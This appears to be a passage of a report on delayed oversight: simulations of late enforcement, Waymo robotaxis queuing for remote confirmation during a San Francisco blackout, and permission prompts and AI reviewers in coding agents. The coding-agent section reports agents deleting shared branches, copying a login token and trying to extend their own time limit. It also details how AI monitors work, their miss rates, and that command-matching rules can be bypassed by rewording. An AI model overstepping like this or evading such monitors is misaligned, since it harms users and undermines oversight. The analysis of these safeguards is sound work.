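With many false alarms, governance loss more than doubled while usefulness hardly changed. Itkin takes this as a warning that overall figures can hide serious harm to a few important agents.

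The experiment gives this reasonable warning little support, because most of the rise in governance loss follows from how the loss is defined. With many false alarms, the classifier wrongly flagged 23% of bridges, and the regulator punished about 20% of all agents. Multiplying the two gives 0.046, almost all of the 0.049 increase. The formula includes this product whether or not a false alarm led to any punishment. When Itkin set the multiplier to 1, so that the labels had no effect on punishment, the loss was still 0.087. Raising the multiplier to 1.8 brought the loss to 0.090, a difference well within random variation.

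Usefulness stayed flat for a similar reason. The labels changed punishment only for flagged bridges, and only by 35%. At any moment about seven harmless or productive bridges were wrongly flagged, which would add roughly one punishment for every hundred the regulator already imposed. A regulator that blocked every flagged agent could do far more damage and might noticeably reduce overall usefulness.

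Itkin also tested whether bridges deserve special attention. When agents influenced only their direct neighbours, dangerous content on bridges led to no more risky behaviour than the same content elsewhere. Itkin then let dangerous content spread from agent to agent and made links between groups 7.5 times as likely. In one such setting, dangerous content reached a peak of 56% of agents when it started on bridges, 56% when it started on well-connected non-bridge agents, and 37% when it started on randomly chosen non-bridge agents. A regulator could therefore look for the agents whose errors matter most by counting connections.

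A regulator that learned how heavily to target bridges did no better. It settled on a multiplier of about 1.5 whether the classifier was perfect or raised many false alarms. Itkin had rewarded it for reducing dangerous activity and false labels on bridges. Heavier punishment could reduce dangerous activity but had no effect on false labels. Because the reward also left out the cost of punishing the wrong agents, it gave the regulator no incentive to lower the multiplier.

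### Delay and classifier errors together

Itkin combined seven delays with the four classifiers and found that wrong labels did not add to the instability caused by delay. The share of runs that ran away was about 6% at delays of up to four steps, 16% at six steps and 30% at eight, and was nearly identical for every classifier. False alarms added about 0.05 to governance loss at every delay. Itkin concludes that delay and classifier errors are separate problems that need separate remedies.

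This independence is also largely built into the model. The regulator computes its alarm level from what the agents actually do, so classifier errors barely enter the feedback loop. Many real supervisors would have to base the alarm on the classifier's labels. Suppose a classifier catches 75% of risky actions and wrongly flags 25% of safe ones. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of risky actions then raises the flagged share by only 5 points. If the regulator adjusts its threshold to keep the same balance point, the gain is halved and the critical delay doubles. Classifier errors would then interact with delay, in this case making the loop more stable because the regulator is less sensitive.

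### What this implies for AI agents

Itkin did not fit either model to data, and a step in the simulations does not correspond to any number of seconds or days. A company therefore can't use the percentages to work out how long it may safely take to respond. The first model still shows that late enforcement can cause large swings without any outside shock, faulty information or conspiracy among the agents.

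A company could estimate its critical delay by measuring how strongly its penalties respond to risky behaviour and how quickly the agents respond to penalties. Suppose it raises penalties by 10% for each percentage point of excess shortcuts, and a 10% rise reduces shortcuts by 0.05 percentage points a day. The gain is then 0.05 per day and the critical delay is about 31 days, so penalties based on month-old figures would be close to the limit. Overshoot would begin at a delay of about a week. If the agents adapted ten times as fast, the critical delay would drop to about three days.

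Real AI agents also differ from the simulated ones in ways that could make oversight more or less stable. An AI model that doesn't learn from penalties while in use resembles a fixed agent, at least until its developers retrain it or change its instructions. The feedback loop then runs through the developers and is probably much slower. Thousands of copies of one model may also react to the same signal in the same way, which would remove some of the variety that dampened the swings in the simulation. Capable agents might even work out how old the regulator's information is and time their behaviour accordingly, whereas the simulated agents distinguished only 36 situations and could not plan together.

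The closest evidence from real language models comes from a follow-up by Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. It concerns AI agents that debate a question while a checker corrects their errors several rounds late. In the mathematical model, each round removes a fixed fraction of the error as it stood δ rounds ago. In the worst case, when the debate itself does nothing to reduce the error, the loop is stable only if that fraction is below

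2 × sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. With no delay, the formula gives the limit of 2 found in the first section for an approval gate.

Itkin then had language models debate numerical estimates while an outside program calculated the corrections. In five of the six models tested, the errors varied more when the corrections came later. This suggests that language models can pass on the instability caused by late corrections, but the program followed a set formula, unlike an ordinary fact-checker. A second study, using 400 factual questions, did not establish whether a longer delay made errors vary more or less, largely because the models often declined to answer.

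## Robotaxis waiting for confirmation in the San Francisco power cut

The agents in Itkin's simulations kept acting while the regulator's response was on its way. But Waymo programs its robotaxis to stop in some situations and wait until a person answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of them to ask for help at about the same time. The answers came late, and the stopped cars added to the traffic jams.

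### How a car asks for help

A Waymo car drives itself, and nobody watches it continuously. In an ambiguous situation, its software can send a question to a remote assistant, who replies with advice that the software may use or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

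Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases the car first asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the car then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request, usually promptly. This confirmation step is an approval gate, and traffic keeps arriving on the street while the car waits.

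### What happened on 20 December

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The times below come from Waymo's filing, the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
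| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach a burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
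| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic as well as stops at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

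The city recorded 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of the transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted at least 53 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true number of incidents was higher, since staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filling in reports.

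Waymo first treated the number of stops as confidential and then released it voluntarily. It has not published how long the stops lasted, how many requests the cars sent or how long the answers took. An outsider would need these figures to reconstruct the queue.

### Why the wait can grow so suddenly

Suppose that 70 assistants take 20 seconds over each answer. Together they can answer 210 requests a minute. Even if fewer requests than that arrive, some cars have to wait, because requests come in random bunches. For random arrivals and answers of varying length, queueing theory gives the average wait as

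average wait = probability that every assistant is busy ÷ (capacity − rate of requests)

The lower part of the fraction is the spare capacity, and as it approaches zero the wait shoots up.

| Requests per minute | Average wait for a free assistant |
|---|---|
| 190 | 1 second |
| 200 | 3.5 seconds |
| 208 | 27 seconds |
| 209 | 57 seconds |
| 210 or more | Grows without limit |

At 190 requests a minute, waits are only one second, but a 10% increase in requests takes the system to the point where it can no longer keep up. A manager judging by the waits might therefore overestimate the spare capacity.

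When requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, the backlog grows by the difference between the two rates. If 260 requests arrive every minute and the assistants answer 210, the backlog grows by 50 a minute and reaches 1,000 after 20 minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits nearly five minutes. Even if demand then drops to 200 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes 100 minutes to clear.

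### One cause, many requests

A company that plans its staffing from average demand can easily miss this danger. Suppose 3,000 cars each send a request every 20 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a parked lorry or a closed lane. The fleet then sends an average of 150 requests a minute. Because the causes are unrelated, busy moments for some cars coincide with quiet ones for others, and the total usually stays close to 150. It would exceed 210 in about one minute a year, so 70 assistants look like more than enough.

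If 750 of those cars drive into a blackout and each starts sending a request every five minutes, they send 150 requests a minute. The other 2,250 cars still send about 110, which brings the total to about 260. The company could not predict this from its records of normal days, because it set its margin above the average by assuming that the cars' problems are independent. A larger fleet smooths out unrelated requests, but if a single cause affects a quarter of the cars, the number affected grows with the fleet.

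The backlog of 1,000 is too high for a fleet of fixed size, because a waiting car does not send new questions. In this example the queue would level off at about 420 cars, when the wait reached about two minutes. It would level off only because those cars had stopped driving, and in a city they would be standing in traffic.

Waymo's real queue must have differed from this example. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the 55 minutes before the company suspended service, and every one had needed a confirmation, the cars would have sent about 127 requests a minute. Seventy assistants, each taking 20 seconds per answer, could have handled those and about 80 other requests a minute. The answers probably took much longer than 20 seconds, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available.

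The software that assigns the requests may also have been at fault. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates that robotaxi companies have inadequate systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many, and that this could cause "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage of staff would explain.

### Did stopped cars create more requests?

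A stopped car can block the one behind it, which may then request help too. This would create a feedback loop, and even a weak one can push requests past capacity when they are already close to it. Suppose the cars would send 190 requests a minute without the loop, and every ten requests lead to one more. The total rises to about 211, just over the limit of 210. If each request led to at least one more on average, requests would keep increasing, whatever the capacity, until no cars were left to send them.

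There are some signs of such a loop. Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo also lists congestion among the possible causes of the 1,593 stops. But a car stuck in a jam reaches fewer dark signals, so congestion may also have reduced the number of requests. Outsiders can't tell which effect was stronger without Waymo's records.

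The stopped cars created work for other people. Residents reported them to the city, dispatchers rang the hotline, and firefighters moved cars by hand. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. People trying to report a blocked ambulance therefore waited because of the same overload that had stopped the car.

### The network and the person

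A car's wait for an answer is the time signals take to travel plus the time it takes for a person to become free and decide. Waymo puts the median one-way network delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a question and its answer together spend about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. Moving the assistants who work abroad to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds per exchange, which makes no practical difference to a car that has been stopped at a junction for five minutes.

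Public debate has nevertheless focused on the network. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), compares their replies. A dash in the table means that the report gives no figure.

| Company | Average one-way network delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
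| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

The report treats the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The distinction between driving and assistance matters most for Tesla, whose staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. A remote assistant who approves a crossing for a stationary car can work safely from an older picture, provided the car checks its surroundings again before it moves.

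Markey had asked for more useful figures, the average and longest times between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure but replied that a truck should stay safe even if no one answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility gave its network delay. Motional wrote that it measures how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request, but didn't give the time.

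All seven companies refused to say how often their cars ask for help. May Mobility argued that companies count these requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies but a weaker one to disclosure, since each company could explain how it counts. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The mix has changed, but these percentages don't show the total number of interactions.

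Every company also said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office contrasts this with federal accident investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can reject bad advice only if it recognises that the advice is wrong, which may be difficult because it tends to ask for help when it is unsure.

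### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, an alert that cut demand after five minutes instead of twenty would leave 250 requests waiting instead of 1,000. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. This gives its cars the reason a signal is dark, so they need to request confirmation less often.

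At the city's hearing on 2 March, the company apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted the company to be able to expand its staff quickly in an emergency. In the example, 260 requests a minute would take 87 assistants instead of 70. The extra 17 would be idle on most days and would need to start within minutes to be of use.

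Waymo's robotaxis also got stuck in two later emergencies. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of cars were stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. On 18 November, robotaxis stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

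Neither event tested the changes to the confirmation step, because the cars faced traffic, flat batteries and water rather than hundreds of dark signals. The flood does suggest that Waymo had become more willing to take cars off the road early, although some still got stuck.

### Should the car have to ask?

Waymo describes the confirmation step as a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. The cars were already programmed with a rule for dark signals and had followed it for hours before the backlog formed. Confirmation is also slowest in a large blackout, when the cars request it most often. Stopping to wait for it can be unsafe, since a stopped car can delay an ambulance.

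The argument for keeping the confirmation step is that a mistake at a junction can kill someone within seconds. A car might take a working signal for a dark one, or fail to understand a police officer directing traffic, and a person looking at the pictures might notice. Waymo says that its cars can confidently recognise dead signals "in most contexts", which implies that in some contexts they can't. The 7,000 crossings don't prove that the cars could manage alone, because an assistant had to approve an unknown number of them first.

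Whether the confirmation step was worthwhile would depend mainly on its catch rate, which is how often an assistant stopped a car that was about to make a harmful crossing. Waymo has not published this rate. The step added delay and little safety if assistants almost always said yes, but many people would accept some waiting if it prevented even one serious collision in several thousand crossings.

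Marking a blacked-out region is a sensible compromise. One judgement about a district replaces hundreds about individual junctions, and the cars can still request confirmation when something else looks unusual. But a wrong judgement affects every car in the district at once. Even a correct one becomes outdated as power returns street by street, so the cars would still have to detect each signal that comes back on.

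Critics have mostly attacked the planning around the confirmations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, argued in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the situation was foreseeable because "California loses power all the time".

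Waymo's representatives said it suspended service late because the electricity company had been too optimistic about when the power would return, and because Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations instead of having their trips cancelled partway. The second reason is partly convincing, since passengers put out in a dark city are worse off. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips while it completed the old ones, which would have reduced the number of cars that would soon be sending requests for help.

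Bryant Walker Smith would count a car as able to drive without human backup if, while it waits for confirmation, it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks a lower classification is arguably more accurate.

### The new rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules require companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis electronically, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict where, when and in what numbers a company's cars operate. In November, for reasons unrelated to confirmations,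 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must train and certify remote assistants and identify them to the DMV. Each assistant needs a valid driver's licence, but a foreign one counts, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. The 30-second limit for answering the emergency line took effect on 1 July 2026, and the person who answers must know the car's situation.

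Neither document mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant. A company could therefore meet the 30-second rule by reserving some staff for the hotline while its cars queued for the rest. The new reports on immobilised cars must include the length of each stop and whether several cars stopped at once, but they won't fully reveal such a queue because they cover only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. They would have left out over 96% of the long stops on 20 December, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves.

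## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes and changes software on a developer's computer. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a login page. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and may repeat this cycle hundreds of times before the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known coding agents.

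By default, early versions of Claude Code asked the developer to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A coding agent often has the same access as the developer, so a bad command can do serious damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but took a step the user had not intended.

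### What the waiting does

A coding agent stops while a permission prompt is open, and its files usually stay the same, so a delayed approval still fits the situation, as it does for a parked Mars rover. Occasionally the action affects something shared, such as a database that a colleague changes in the meantime, and the approval can be out of date when it arrives.

The main drawback of permission prompts is lost working time. Suppose an agent works for two minutes between prompts, and the developer takes 15 seconds to notice and answer each one. The agent is then idle for 11% of the time, which is tolerable. But if the developer starts a long task and goes to lunch for an hour, the agent may work for only two minutes before stopping at a prompt. A developer who runs four agents at once can spend up to 44% of the day answering prompts, in scattered 15-second interruptions. Running four agents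 is realistic. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions open in parallel.

Many developers respond by removing the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
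| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that begin with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who have written rules. Allowing Python is almost as permissive as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

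OpenAI found the same habit among people using Codex inside the company. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent prompts make a system less secure, because frustrated users switch the protection off, write rules that are too loose, or approve commands they don't understand.

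Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

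The agent makes one request at a time and waits for the answer, so the delay reduces how much work gets done but does not cause instability in the control theory sense. Answering many prompts also wears down the reviewer's attention.

### Do people read what they approve?

Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Judging whether review works requires the catch rate, the share of bad requests that reviewers stop. Waymo has not published this rate for its confirmations.

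Anthropic measured whether people approve dangerous commands in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

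The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
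| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89%.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted command at random. If it did not, some of the decline could be because people who get through 50 prompts tend to click quickly from the start.

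The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful than developers usually are. They had nothing to lose if a study environment was wiped, and they didn't know the project well enough to recognise an unusual command. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and many harmful actions in real work are less obvious than the planted ones. The testers' 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how developers perform in their own projects, but even three times that rate would be less than half of auto mode's.

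Another limitation is that the trial counted only harmful commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging auto mode also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless actions. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, published in March 2026, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees' sessions.

The same evaluation included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Its later claim that auto mode matches or beats manual review is consistent with this, because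 the comparison there is with a typical user clicking through prompts.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that Claude Code's auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic commissioned the outside tests that it cites. In one set of adversarial tests, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

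### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for severity.

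Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the trial because the users were doing their own work, but they were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more work where a mistake would be severe, and they would show more severe harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give them more chances to go wrong and bias the comparison the other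 way.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged many harmless auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful. Because of the broad rules, a user in manual mode may also never have seen a prompt for the harmful action, so the figures may partly reflect a lack of review rather than careless review.

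### Auto mode as selective oversight

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. It has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which Claude Code handles a proposed action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the review.
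2. With a few exceptions, reading files and editing them in the project folder go ahead without review. Developers can usually undo edits, since version control software keeps earlier copies of the project.
3. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews most of the rest, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

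The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or most command results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed those results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions.

How much the user can authorise depends on the risk.

| Treatment in auto mode | Examples |
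|---|---|
| Goes ahead | Editing project files, installing software the project already lists, sending ordinary changes to the project's own repository |
| Blocked unless the user specifically asks for it | Releasing software to customers, overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk |
| Never approved | Sending secrets or private code to an outside destination |

Actions in the middle group require a specific request from the user. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to clean up a repository does not authorise it to overwrite the shared history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite that history does. An approval normally covers one action. For actions in the last group, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

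The classifier's most common mistake is misjudging what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March evaluation, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook an earlier remark by the user for permission. For example, the user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without mentioning that this would overwrite history.

When an action is blocked, the agent normally continues by another route instead of waiting for a person. This is a safe fallback, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

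Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If the classifier fails to return a decision, the action does not run. In an unattended session, no user is present to approve a blocked action, so it stays blocked and the agent continues with its other work.

Users can add their own checkpoints. For example, a rule can require a prompt before the agent sends changes to a shared repository. But the rule matches the wording of the command, so the same command written differently can run without triggering the prompt. A user can also tell the agent to wait for a review before releasing anything, and the classifier will enforce this. The classifier may lose the instruction if Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a formal rule where the user needs a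 guarantee.

Like a person reading a prompt, the classifier can misjudge a command whose effects are hidden. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. In one, a tool for copying a project to a test folder also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command first in an isolated copy of the system and showing the reviewer what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. A person would probably also find such a report easier to judge than the command.

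### How Codex draws the line

OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's usual settings let it read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

Users can change how often Codex asks for approval. Under the strictest policy, it runs only known safe commands without asking. Under the most permissive, it never asks, but the sandbox is a separate setting and can still restrict what it does.

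Permission requests go to the user by default. Since April 2026, users have been able to send them to a separate AI agent instead, using a feature called Auto-review. The agent allows low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk actions, and refuses critical-risk actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the feature handles refusals.

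| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files and editing the project | Whatever the sandbox permits, including many commands |
| Information for the reviewer | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands |
| Repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, stops the current turn |
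| No verdict | Action does not run | Action does not run |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the remaining 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of the 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so auto-review reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to 3.

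In OpenAI's safety tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. This is close to auto mode's 89% in Anthropic's trial, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures don't show which system is safer. The Codex reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier, but more of it comes from sources that could mislead it. It also doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit. OpenAI advises developers to save their work to version control often.

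OpenAI also recommends changing the sandbox boundary if too many ordinary actions need review, instead of having the reviewer approve them repeatedly. The same advice makes sense when the reviewer is a person.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts editing, and the user can accept it or ask for changes.

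A plan is useful to review because it describes the work in terms of the user's goal, which the user understands better than the agent does. The reviewer sees it before the agent starts the work. There is usually only one plan, where there may be dozens of commands, so the reviewer can spend several minutes on it.

The 39% figure shows that people who approve almost every command are still willing to disagree with the agent on questions they care about. It does not show that they are good at spotting danger in plans, since a user may reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they prefer another approach. Anthropic has not reported testing how many people would notice a harmful step planted in a plan.

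*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, similarly found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but neither concern nor awareness of past incidents was consistently associated with more careful approval, so warnings about the risks may not help. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical software reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

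Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a gap between a user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent then does. They cite a research agent that hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Reviewing a reasonable plan to run the experiments within the limit would not have revealed this. Plan review therefore works best with an automatic check on each action. Claude Code combines the two by letting a user accept a plan and have auto mode supervise its execution.

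Some developers keep a second point of review for actions that affect other people. Kai Zhou reads each comment Claude Code writes for him on a colleague's work before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages and emails. Both appear in an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, so they may not be typical, but their choices are sensible, because an email is easy for a person to judge and can't be taken back once sent.

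Experienced users also seem to shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

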